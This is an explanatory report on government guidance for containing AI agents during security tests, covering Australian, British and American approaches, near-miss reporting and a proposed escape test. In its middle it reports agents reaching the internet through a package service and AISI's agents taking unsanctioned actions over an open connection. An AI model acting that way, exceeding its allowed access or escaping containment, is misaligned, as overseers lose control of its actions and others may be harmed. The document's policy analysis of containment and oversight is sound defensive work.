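Australia's guidance is the closest thing to an official standard for containing AI agents under test. The Australian Signals Directorate published it on November 12, 2026, mainly for the leaders who authorize such tests. It calls for short-lived credentials, tested shutdown procedures, and an assessment beforehand of how an agent might misuse its tools, permissions and network access. That assessment could include the test of whether containment is adequate. The guidance is not legally binding.

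An earlier document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), had wider support but was less specific to testing. Agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, including the NSA, helped to write it. It covers the use of agents in organizations' computer systems in general.

Britain has so far preferred cooperation to requirements. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it hoped to help establish good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. On the same day, October 12, the government announced that it was considering stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers will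 also look at how organizations could identify and report near misses.

Reporting near misses might prompt other evaluators to check their own connections sooner. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package service on May 26, eight weeks before the company publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators may not act on a warning even when they get one, and AISI's agents were taking unsanctioned actions over an open connection only four days after OpenAI's disclosure.

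In the United States, CAISI's evaluations and the White House's newer testing framework are voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what testing standards CAISI would use, and that the administration was considering mandatory reviews of new models. Such reviews would require developers to have their models tested, but would not necessarily require testers to contain the models.

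No published American, British or Australian rule seems to set binding containment requirements specifically for tests of offensive AI agents. A classified US military range would still need its normal accreditation, whose controls mostly guard against an attacker who starts outside the range. The authorizing official can attach further conditions without a new law, though. One condition could be an escape test in which an independent team starts with control of each part of the boundary in turn.
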